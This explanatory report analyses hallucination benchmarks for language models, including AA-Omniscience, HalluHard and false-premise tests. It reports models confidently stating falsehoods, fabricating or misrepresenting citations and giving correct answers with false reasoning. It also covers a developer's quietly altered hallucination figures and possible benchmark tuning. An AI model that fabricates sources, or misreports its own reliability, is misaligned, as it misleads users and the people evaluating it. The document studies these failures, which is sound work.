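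Alansari and Luqman write that misleading questions consistently raised the hallucination rate, but their results include four exceptions. The larger of two Qwen3 models gave false answers to 54% of the misleading questions and, by the same calculation, 64% of the others. It did especially badly on Arab culture, getting 77% wrong. So a model with large gaps in its knowledge may do worse on a plain question about pearl-diving terms than on an absurd one about the sun rising at sunset.

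These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce. Of 1,153 candidate questions, Alansari and Luqman kept only 327 that at least three of the same 17 models had answered falsely. They added 500 new questions aimed at the weaknesses they had found. In this set, they also noticed that rewording a question on the same subject could change the answer. Some models correctly said that cracking one's fingers causes no disease, but when asked whether it could lead to arthritis, they suggested that it might.

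Questions about invented people, places and organisations are a purer test of false premises, because no knowledge can supply an answer. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 750 such questions, plus 750 each about events after the models' training, obscure but real facts, and values deleted from a document supplied with the question. In August 2026 they tested 14 models on all 3,000 questions with reasoning switched off. GPT-4o mini stated a falsehood without qualification on 65% of the questions, GPT-5.4-mini on 63%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 16% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 11%.

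The researchers also gave each model an "epistemic honesty" score from 0 to 1. Holding back makes up 30% of the score, avoiding unqualified falsehoods 45%, and calibration on the remaining answers 25%. Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 0.81 and GPT-4o mini last with 0.31. The models differed most on invented things, where scores ran from 0.11 to 0.93. They did worst on obscure facts (0.40 on average) and best on deleted values (0.68). Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented things but first on deleted values, so the model best at rejecting a fictitious institute may not be the best at noticing a gap in a document.

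The exact percentages are doubtful because a program with fixed rules classified the answers. Two people checked a sample of 560 answers and found that the program had overstated the share of unqualified falsehoods by about 15 percentage points on average. The error was larger for other companies' models than for Claude models, which exaggerated Claude's lead. Even so, the four Claude models kept the top four places when the researchers rescored the sample with the human labels. The study also excluded models that reason before answering if it could not switch that reasoning off.

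A more basic weakness is that a model could get a perfect score for restraint by declining every question. Şenol and colleagues ruled this out for the documents by restoring the deleted values, after which the models answered 99% of the questions correctly. They ran no similar check for invented things, such as adding questions about real but little-known institutes. Some of the restraint in that category may therefore reflect a general tendency to decline questions.

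### Removing the options

A simple formula shows how much blind guessing adds to a multiple-choice score. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

With four options, a model that scores 66% would know only about 55% of the answers.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) provides a way to check this. It removed the four options from questions in GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and had a panel of five models judge the written answers. Average accuracy across 11 models fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Random guessing could account for 11 of the 15 points that the average model lost, but only 3 of the 14 that the best one lost, since the formula puts its knowledge at 88%. The best model must also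 have benefited from recognising or eliminating options, unless the judges were too strict. (They counted a tied vote as wrong, which would lower the scores for written answers.)

In medicine, the reported drops in accuracy when answer options are removed range from almost nothing to more than 30 points. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions and found that average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without. If every question had four options, guessing would explain only about 6 of those 31 points. The gap between small and large models also widened without options, so multiple-choice results make small models look more capable than they are.

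But *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects on 162 cases from MMLU-Pro. Without the answer options, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 90.7% to 88.9%, and neither change was statistically significant. Gemini's net loss of three cases came from 11 that it got wrong only without the options and 8 that it got wrong only with them.

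The two studies' results probably differ partly because the researchers adapted and marked the questions differently. Bajwa and colleagues removed the words "Which of the following" along with the options, and clinicians accepted synonyms for the official diagnosis. Leaving that phrase in can make a question unanswerable, as it did for the 14 MMLU questions in the study by Sadi and colleagues. The clinicians also judged 17 of Gemini's 18 errors without options to be medically reasonable answers that differed from the key. But Bajwa and colleagues ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, so the models may have been able to look things up. The small drop is therefore weak evidence about what the models could do from memory.

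*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models did better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions even when they saw only the options. Some of this may come from obvious cues, such as one option being more detailed than the others, but the models' written reasoning often went beyond such cues, for instance by inferring the missing question from what the options had in common.

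In calculation problems, multiple-choice options can lead a model from a wrong result to the correct answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared how the same models performed when choosing an option and when writing a program to compute the answer. When the program's result was far off, the models often reached the same wrong number in the multiple-choice version and then chose the closest option. In the clearest cases, they wrote that their result was not among the options.

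### Right answers with false explanations

A student who asks a model for help with an exam question usually also wants to know why the answer is right. In *An Evaluation Of Artificial Hallucination Rates In Large Language Models*, Tan, Ng and colleagues asked four chatbots 50 multiple-choice pharmacology questions and requested an answer, its reasoning and supporting evidence for each. Two subject experts checked each part.

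GPT-4o chose the correct option on 84% of the questions, but its explanation was faulty for 6 of those 42 correct answers, so it gave both a correct answer and valid reasoning on only 72%. For a learner, a faulty explanation can be worse than a wrong answer, because the answer key will seem to confirm the explanation. The experts accepted 3 of the 99 references that GPT-4o supplied.

With only 50 questions, the differences between the four chatbots were not statistically significant, and all four (the others were Gemini 1.5, Copilot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old. The newer GPT-5 still had part of the problem. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, it matched or beat senior trainees on a 2024 exam for orthopaedic surgeons, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented their source. This happened even when the answer was correct and the reasoning was otherwise sound.

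### One question in four forms

One case from Bajwa and colleagues shows what a model can gain from each form of the question. A 47-year-old man with high blood pressure has had severe chest pain and shortness of breath for two hours. His blood pressure is 110/50, he has a blowing diastolic murmur (a heart sound between beats), and the pulses in his groin are weak on both sides. An ECG shows left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The question asks for the most likely diagnosis. The answer is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

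**With ten options**, a random guess is right 10% of the time. The model can eliminate mitral valve prolapse and aortic stenosis, which typically cause murmurs during the heartbeat, not between beats, and hypertensive crisis, which a pressure of 110/50 rules out. A random guess among the remaining seven is right 14% of the time. If the model also works out that the weak pulses point to the aorta, only aortic dissection and thoracic aortic aneurysm are left, and a random guess is right half the time, without the model having to come up with the word "dissection" itself.

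Replacing "Aortic dissection" with "None of the other answers" would leave the aneurysm on the list. An aneurysm can lead to a dissection, so a model that chose the aneurysm would be wrong but not absurd, and the error would be weak evidence of whether the model had understood the case.

Without options, the model has to produce the diagnosis itself. It can't rule out answers from a list, but it can still guess a common condition. For sudden chest pain in a middle-aged smoker, a good guess would be a heart attack, which is wrong here. The same guess would be right in an easier case, so removing the options makes lucky answers less frequent but still possible. The result also depends on the marker, who has to decide whether a broader answer such as "acute aortic syndrome" counts.

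The question can also contain a false premise, such as "Why does this man's aortic stenosis cause a diastolic murmur?" A good answer would point out that aortic stenosis typically causes a systolic murmur and that the other findings suggest a dissection. A model that can state these facts may still explain the murmur as asked. But a model that objects to every question would pass even with no medical knowledge. To catch this, a tester could add a matching question with a true premise, such as why a dissection can cause a diastolic murmur. The tear can stop the aortic valve from closing, so that blood leaks back. If half the premises were false, a model that always objected would judge only half of them correctly.

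When the question also asks for an explanation, a model that picked "Aortic dissection" by elimination has to connect the diagnosis to the patient's symptoms. If it attributes the murmur to a narrowed valve, the explanation is false even though the answer is right, and a marker who checks only the letter will miss the error. Guessing is unlikely to produce a good explanation, but a recited textbook list of symptoms can look like one. The ECG would help a marker tell a real explanation from a recited list. The thickened heart muscle most likely comes from years of high blood pressure, so an explanation that lists it as a sign of the dissection is wrong.

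## AA-Omniscience: short factual questions in 42 fields

Each question in AA-Omniscience asks for one name, number or date, which the model must recall without answer options to eliminate or a patient history to reason from. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, it had 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose the domains partly for their economic weight (together they account for 44% of US wages), so the questions lean more towards professional knowledge than a university syllabus would.

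### How the questions are made

An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people reviewed and validated them. The agent took facts from authoritative publications, such as official documentation, using the latest versions where possible. It turned each fact into a question, then checked that the question had a single answer and that an expert could answer it without having read the source.

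For example, the draft question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It rejected a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because knowing Python doesn't help answer it. The rule about sources has an exception for subjects such as law, where experts need to know the text itself. Some legal questions therefore refer to particular sections or provisions, which requires a different kind of recall from knowing a fact about anatomy.

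Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the test hard. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this selection makes error rates higher than they would be in ordinary use.

The instructions tend to have the opposite effect, because they state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Few people add this to their own questions, so models are probably more cautious on the test than in ordinary use. The instructions don't specify how much better it is to decline, so they don't settle whether a model that is 60% sure should answer.

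One sample question asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, in which a traveller happens to look at the only real barn in an area full of painted façades. The reference answer is Carl Ginet, though the example is better known from Alvin Goldman's work. "Carl Ginet" is graded correct and "Alvin Goldman" incorrect. If a model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been either of them, the reply counts as an abstention even though it includes the right name. The fourth grade, partially correct, is for answers with the wrong level of detail, like the "25" for the heating value of coal coke in the earlier example.

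Another language model marks the answers. At launch it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human markers more closely than the three alternatives Jackson and colleagues tried. Its instructions are not entirely consistent, since they count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28. A partially correct answer neither gains nor loses a point, so a few such inconsistencies should have little effect on the net score.

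### The launch results

Of the 36 models in the first round, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The table shows four of the models. The numbers of wrong answers, and the net scores for Haiku and GPT-5, were calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues published.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
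|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions because it declined fewer questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but gave more wrong answers than right ones, because it could answer so few questions correctly.

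Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with a hallucination rate even higher than GPT-5's, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. It answered more questions correctly but was no more likely to express uncertainty.

A model's score can also improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Suppose Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 36%, it would have answered 18 wrongly. To score 7 points higher at the 50% rate, Opus 5 would have needed about 59 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The 14-point rise would then reflect only about two more wrong answers per 100 questions. Most of the rise would come from the rate's denominator, the number of questions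 not answered correctly, which would have fallen from 50 to about 41.

### Version 1.1

Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, then added new ones. It also revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, and now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the marker. Most models score lower than on the previous version because the questions are harder, so comparing a model's results on the two versions doesn't show whether it has improved.

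At the start of November 2026, before Google released Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis listed these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at a lower effort setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

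With 3,000 questions, Fable's net score has a sampling margin of error of about 3 points either way. The gap between Fable and Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than that margin implies because both models answered the same questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is less likely to be due to chance.

The Claude scores are also labelled "Default Fallback", meaning that a different model answers some of the questions. OpenAI used a similar arrangement for requests the provider refused when it tested Fable 5.1 on medical questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in place of the earlier Fable 5. Some of Fable 5.1's 68% may therefore come from another model's answers.

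Artificial Analysis has also published a new sample of the questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so the sample is representative. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of leaked questions, because it was made at launch, before models had time to train on the new sample.

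### Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

Fable 5.1 and Argon can have about the same net score while behaving very differently. Out of 100 questions, Fable answers 68 correctly. Its net score is 46, so it gets 68 − 46 = 22 wrong and declines the other 10 or answers them partially correctly. Of the 32 questions it doesn't answer correctly, it gets 22 wrong, a hallucination rate of 69%.

Argon's 4% rate is the lowest on the list, but its net score is not in the top three, so it can't be much above 46. If it is 46, and $c$ is the number of correct answers per 100 questions, then

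$$c-0.04\,(100-c)=46,\qquad c=\frac{50}{1.04}\approx 48.$$

Argon would then get about 48 questions right and 2 wrong, and would decline the other 50 or answer them partially correctly. With a lower net score, it would get fewer questions right but still no more than about 4 wrong, because it gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right.

Argon is probably the better choice for a student writing about an unfamiliar subject. It gives 50 answers, 2 of which are false, and when it declines to answer, the student knows to look the fact up. Fable gives 90 answers, 22 of which are false, and a student who sees only a name or date can't tell which ones.

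An expert who can spot a false answer, or check one in a minute, might prefer Fable because it supplies 20 more correct answers. That advantage shrinks when checking is slow. Switching from Argon to Fable brings 40 more answers to check, 20 of them right and 20 wrong, so the extra answers are about as reliable as a coin toss. (A student in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers should also choose Fable, since a coin toss is better than a blank.)

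The two models tie only because the test deducts exactly one point for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest deducting half a point as a possible change. The next table shows how the size of the deduction affects the scores of the two models and Gemini 4 Carbon, which by the same calculation gets about 59 questions right and 5 wrong.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon (if its net score is 46) |
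|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | 24 | 49 | 44 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | 29 |

Each of the three models ranks first at some penalty for false answers. At a penalty of half a point, Fable and Carbon are nearly tied. Argon leads only if a false answer does several times as much harm as a correct one does good, as it might when the question is about a drug dose.

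Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, instead of using the net score. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. With these weights, Argon would get about 9.6 points and Fable about 8.4, even though accuracy counts twice as much as the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would still get 5 points.

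### Differences between domains

When the benchmark launched, no model led in every subject area. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, and GPT-5.1 led in business. Some weaker models also did well in particular subjects; Grok 4 Fast, for example, was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

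A model can lead in net score by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of them. Grok 4's first place in health, for example, doesn't show that it answered the most health questions correctly. Separate figures for accuracy and hallucination rate in health would be more useful to someone choosing a model to answer medical questions.

The results also don't show which domain is hardest, because Artificial Analysis presents them in a chart that colours the best score in each domain green and the worst red. If the models' net scores were spread evenly from −30 to 20 in law and from 10 to 60 in health, law would be far harder, but the two columns would look identical. The chart for version 1.1 uses the same method. Readers therefore can't use AA-Omniscience to check whether law is harder for models than physics, as the older MMLU-Pro results suggested.

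Comparisons between individual topics would be even less reliable. Version 1.1 averages 71 questions per topic, so an accuracy of 50% on one topic has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Jackson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about domains from the original public sample, which averaged about 100 questions per domain.

### Model size

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic seldom publish this number, so Jackson and colleagues compared only open-weight models. Larger models were clearly more accurate, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 at the top. But larger models were not consistently better at declining questions they couldn't answer.

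Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family because its hallucination rate was only 51%, one of the lowest at the time. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with only 9 billion parameters, also beat models of similar or greater size. A likely reason is that a model needs capacity to store rare facts, while developers can train a model of any size to decline to answer, mostly in post-training.

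General ability was also a poor guide to performance on AA-Omniscience. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index of the time, which covered science, coding and mathematics, but had high hallucination rates and low net scores on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had fallen behind on most tests but still scored well on this one.

### English sources and wrong answer keys

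All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. A high score in law is therefore weak evidence of how well a model knows German or Brazilian law. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information that first appeared in 2025, so a model with older training data had only a slight disadvantage.

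Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may have phrased the questions in a way that suits related models, and they suggest using several models to write future questions. GPT-5 itself still did not score above zero at launch, though it might have scored even lower on questions it had not written.

The agent could also have misread a source, and a wrong answer key distorts scores more here than in an ordinary exam benchmark. A model that gives the true answer loses a point instead of gaining one, a difference of two points, while a model that declines loses nothing. If 3% of the keys were wrong, a model that knew all the true answers would lose 6 points of net score. Wrong keys therefore favour cautious models such as Argon over less cautious ones such as Fable. Artificial Analysis corrected some questions for version 1.1, but its difficulty filter, like the one for Humanity's Last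 Exam, tends to keep questions with wrong keys.

Chance variation between runs is a smaller concern. Artificial Analysis asks each model the questions only once, but when Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models, net scores varied by about half a point.

### OpenAI's own rate for GPT-6 Astra

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be very different from those on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol at maximum effort on AA-Omniscience.

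OpenAI's figure also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), written for Fortune, compared archived copies of the announcement. The first copies, from early that afternoon, listed Astra's rate as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m., when the page had become widely visible, Astra's rate was 2%, and Sol's had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the next evening, both rates were back to their original values.

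OpenAI told Fortune that most of its test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and set-up, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. That is plausible, and Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common. But two points make a large difference at rates this low. About one case in 24 is a hallucination at 4.2%, compared with one in 50 at 2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy objected that OpenAI had published almost nothing about the test, not even the number of items.

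The different denominators explain part of the gap between 4.2% and 51%. If Astra answered 60% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 51% would mean wrong answers to about 20 questions in 100. Sol, whose accuracy was 4 points lower, would have been wrong on about 40. If OpenAI divides by all cases, as it did for its 2025 figures, the proper comparison is between 4.2% and roughly 20%.

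The rest of the gap must come from the content of the tests. Artificial Analysis selects questions that leading models get wrong and allows no search, while OpenAI doesn't describe what its benchmark contains. OpenAI's benchmark may not test facts about the outside world. The announcement lists the 4.2% under alignment, and elsewhere describes a "capability-hallucination" test of false claims that a model makes about its own abilities, on which Astra did three times better than Sol. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is also about three, so the two results may well come from the same test. In that case the 4.2% would not measure whether Astra knows the author of a thought experiment. Astra is clearly better than Sol in both companies' results.

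OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test of factual errors, which uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a false answer from an earlier model. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially at settings with little reasoning.

OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use, because it uses conversations that tend to produce hallucinations. The selection may also favor the newer model, Astra. If some of the reported errors were Sol's, then some questions were chosen because Sol had failed them, while none were chosen that way for Astra. The set includes only conversations in which a user noticed something wrong, so it leaves out false answers that nobody caught.

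## HalluHard: research questions answered at length with citations

A student writing an essay usually needs several paragraphs with sources, not a single name or date. HalluHard, released in February 2026 by Fan and colleagues at EPFL and two research institutes in Tübingen, measures how often the sources cited in such answers support the text. It tested models that came out between August and December 2025, so the figures below are for systems about a year old.

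### Questions and conversations

The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues took abstracts from arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers, and had GPT-5-mini turn them into questions. Half the papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. Fan and colleagues used only papers published up to 2023, so that the models would probably have seen them in training.

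One question is about how survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last, handles cases that drop out of a study early. It reads like a textbook question and doesn't name the paper it is based on, so a model can use any source as long as it cites one.

After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user, reading the conversation and writing a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. The published wording for legal questions requires a citation at the end of every sentence that relies on an outside source.

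### How the judge checks a claim

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues scored each model on only 100 of the 250 research questions. They sampled five claims from each answer, so a model's score depends on up to 1,500 claims. A chain of programs then checks each claim:

1. An extractor picks out claims that have a citation. It skips claims without one, as well as statements of uncertainty.
2. A planner writes search queries, five results at a time, and stops when it has enough evidence or has searched five times.
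3. The program downloads the most promising sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per search, and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages.
4. The judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the cited work exists and matches the details given, and whether it supports the whole claim. If either check fails, the claim is unsupported. When the judge can't decide, a model with its own search tool takes over.

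An older checker, SAFE, reads only search-result snippets. It rejected a correct claim about leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, because the snippets didn't mention the decay in question. HalluHard's judge accepted the claim after finding the discussion in the cited review article.

Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE.

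The 87.9% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most claims in this part of the test fail. If 80% of the claims in those ten answers were unsupported, a judge that failed every claim would have agreed with the postgraduates 80% of the time. Still, if the judge is wrong about 12% of claims, its mistakes can shift the rate by at most 12 points, so a measured rate of 84% could really be as low as 72%.

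Some of the judge's mistakes came from being too strict. It rejected one reference for giving the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. Another claim cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to guide struggling students with questions, and added sample questions about physics. The judge rejected the claim because the sample questions weren't in the book, but the postgraduates accepted it.

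The judge can also be too lenient. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited case doesn't state. The human reviewer agreed with 94% of the judge's verdicts on legal references and 86% of those on content. The reviewer had to agree or disagree with each verdict, which may produce more agreement than judging the claims without seeing the verdicts.

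### Results for research questions

The table gives unsupported-claim rates for seven of the models, with the legal questions for comparison. Fan and colleagues did not test the open-weight models with search, and they left out Gemini's search tool because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

| Model | Research | Research, with search | Legal | Legal, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
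| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 52.6% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 29.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1% | | 46.0% | |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 88.6% | | 55.7% | |
| GPT-5 (no reasoning) | 91.1% | | 52.8% | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 93.5% | | 70.0% | |
| GPT-5-nano | 96.9% | | 77.3% | |

Without search, no model got below 75% on research questions. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same company. The 1,500 claims come from only 100 conversations, and claims in the same conversation probably tend to fail together, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

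Obscure papers can't be the whole explanation. If questions based on little-cited papers produced half of the sampled claims, and all of those claims failed, they would account for 50 of GPT-5.2-thinking's 75 points. The other 25 would have to come from questions based on much-cited papers, so about half of the claims there would have failed too. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives at least 68%. Most of the details in even a famous paper can be niche facts, which may explain these failures.

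The legal rates are 20 to 42 points lower. A likely reason is that textbooks, court opinions and websites often restate the holding of a leading case, while the details of a scientific paper seldom appear outside it. Search helped much less in law, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search than without it.

With search, Opus 4.5 averaged a 30% hallucination rate across the four subjects. In the three subjects with citations, that rate counts claims that the cited source doesn't support, some of which are true. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that even top models with search produce incorrect information in nearly a third of cases, which isn't quite what the test measures.

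The article also suggests that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, two Chinese open-weight models, may have tuned them for benchmark scores, because they do well on other tests but badly on HalluHard. The research questions can't settle this, since almost every model is close to the ceiling on them. GLM-4.7 was 21 points worse than GPT-5-thinking on the law questions but only 3 points worse on the research questions.

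### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but its content failures only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The two categories overlap because the judge is instructed to count every failed reference as a content failure too, on the reasoning that a source nobody can identify can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from these content failures leaves the claims that failed despite a sound reference, which are the content failures as defined at the start.

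| Research questions | All unsupported claims | Reference fails | Reference sound, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, the last column hardly changes, even though search helped a little with content. With search, many more claims had a sound reference, so more claims could fail on content. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that failed fell from about 66% to 49%. For Opus, it fell from about 74% to 24%.

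A reader who only checks that the sources exist would therefore catch more than a third of GPT-5.2-thinking's unsupported claims when it works from memory, but only about an eighth when it searches. (Not every reference failure is an invented reference, since a wrong page number is enough.)

Fan and colleagues suggest that models get a paper's content wrong more often than its reference because titles and authors appear in many bibliographies in the training text, while the details are usually only in the full paper. Search doesn't fully fix this because most papers are PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs directly from the links they found, so a model could cite a paper correctly with little access to its contents.

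Claude also cited many more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in content failures. If so, Opus 4.5's 29.6% partly reflects easier sources, and a student whose lecturer doesn't accept encyclopedias would benefit less from it. The judge may also widen the gap, because it reads only about 1,500 words of evidence and could miss a supporting sentence deep in a long paper.

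*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) provides some evidence that reading more of the source helps. It varied how much of each source a small research agent (4 billion parameters) could see before writing, and this amount was the main limit on how many cited claims the sources supported. Even at the best setting, the sources did not support about 42% of cited claims. The study used one model and a single run, and it always showed the opening of a paper first, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing more text from the effect of seeing later parts.

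The same study checked whether the agent cited the papers that a human author had cited on the topic. One version had its best support rate while finding few of those papers, so it was accurately describing the wrong sources. HalluHard has no such check, so a model can lower its unsupported-claim rate by accurately describing weak sources.

### Later turns in a conversation

In law, research and medicine, unsupported claims became more common over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model's own earlier mistakes, since at each turn it continues from the whole conversation so far, including its errors. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer in the research conversations reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%), GPT-5.2-thinking 19 of 152 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.5 10 of 256 (4%).

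Repeated references can't account for much of the increase in a model like Opus. Its second and third answers contributed up to 1,000 sampled claims, and ten repeated references would affect only a few of them unless the model cited each one many times. But an early mistake can also lead to later errors without being repeated. The model playing the user bases its next question on the previous answer, so a false statement in the first answer can become a false premise in the second question.

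The follow-up questions may also be harder. The published instructions for legal conversations require the simulated user to ask something "specific and focused". A conversation might begin with how survival analysis treats early dropouts and move on to how a particular method behaves when the sickest patients drop out first, which far fewer papers cover.

In programming, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the change in questions. Users first ask for a whole program and later ask for a fix to one function, which leaves less room for inventing code that doesn't exist. If narrower questions make programming easier, they could also make research harder, independently of any earlier mistakes.

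A tester could separate the two causes by asking the same follow-up question in a new conversation. Fan and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. A user who starts a new conversation for each question would avoid mistakes carried over from earlier answers, but would still get worse answers to harder questions.

### More reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers helped only slightly on research questions. The hallucination rate fell from 91.1% to 87.3% for GPT-5, from 79.4% to 75.3% for GPT-5.2, and from 90.1% to 88.6% for DeepSeek. On medical guidelines, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with reasoning than without it.

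In law, the effect was larger for GPT-5.2. Its hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

Reasoning probably helps more in some subjects than in others because it can help a model apply a rule it has learned or drop a claim that doesn't fit, but can't supply a particular paper's findings. Search had a much larger effect on research questions, lowering GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate by 23 points, while reasoning had lowered it by 4.

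Fan and colleagues also noticed that models wrote longer and more detailed answers at higher effort, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. The number of unsupported claims can therefore rise even when the rate falls. Opus 4.5's legal answers yielded 1,184 claims at low effort, of which 46.2% were unsupported, and 1,454 at high effort, of which 44.8% were unsupported. The number of unsupported claims thus rose from about 547 to about 651. For GPT-5.2, both the rate and the number fell between no reasoning and high effort. Its unsupported claims dropped from about 588 to about 380, even though it cited 920 different sources instead of 647.

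### Invented papers and obscure ones

High hallucination rates on HalluHard could mean that models readily make things up, or that obscure details are hard to get exactly right. To find out which, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions in five subjects. Art and research each had 50 questions about invented works and 50 about real but little-known ones. The real artworks came from lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Geography, history and science each had 50 questions about things either invented or extremely obscure.

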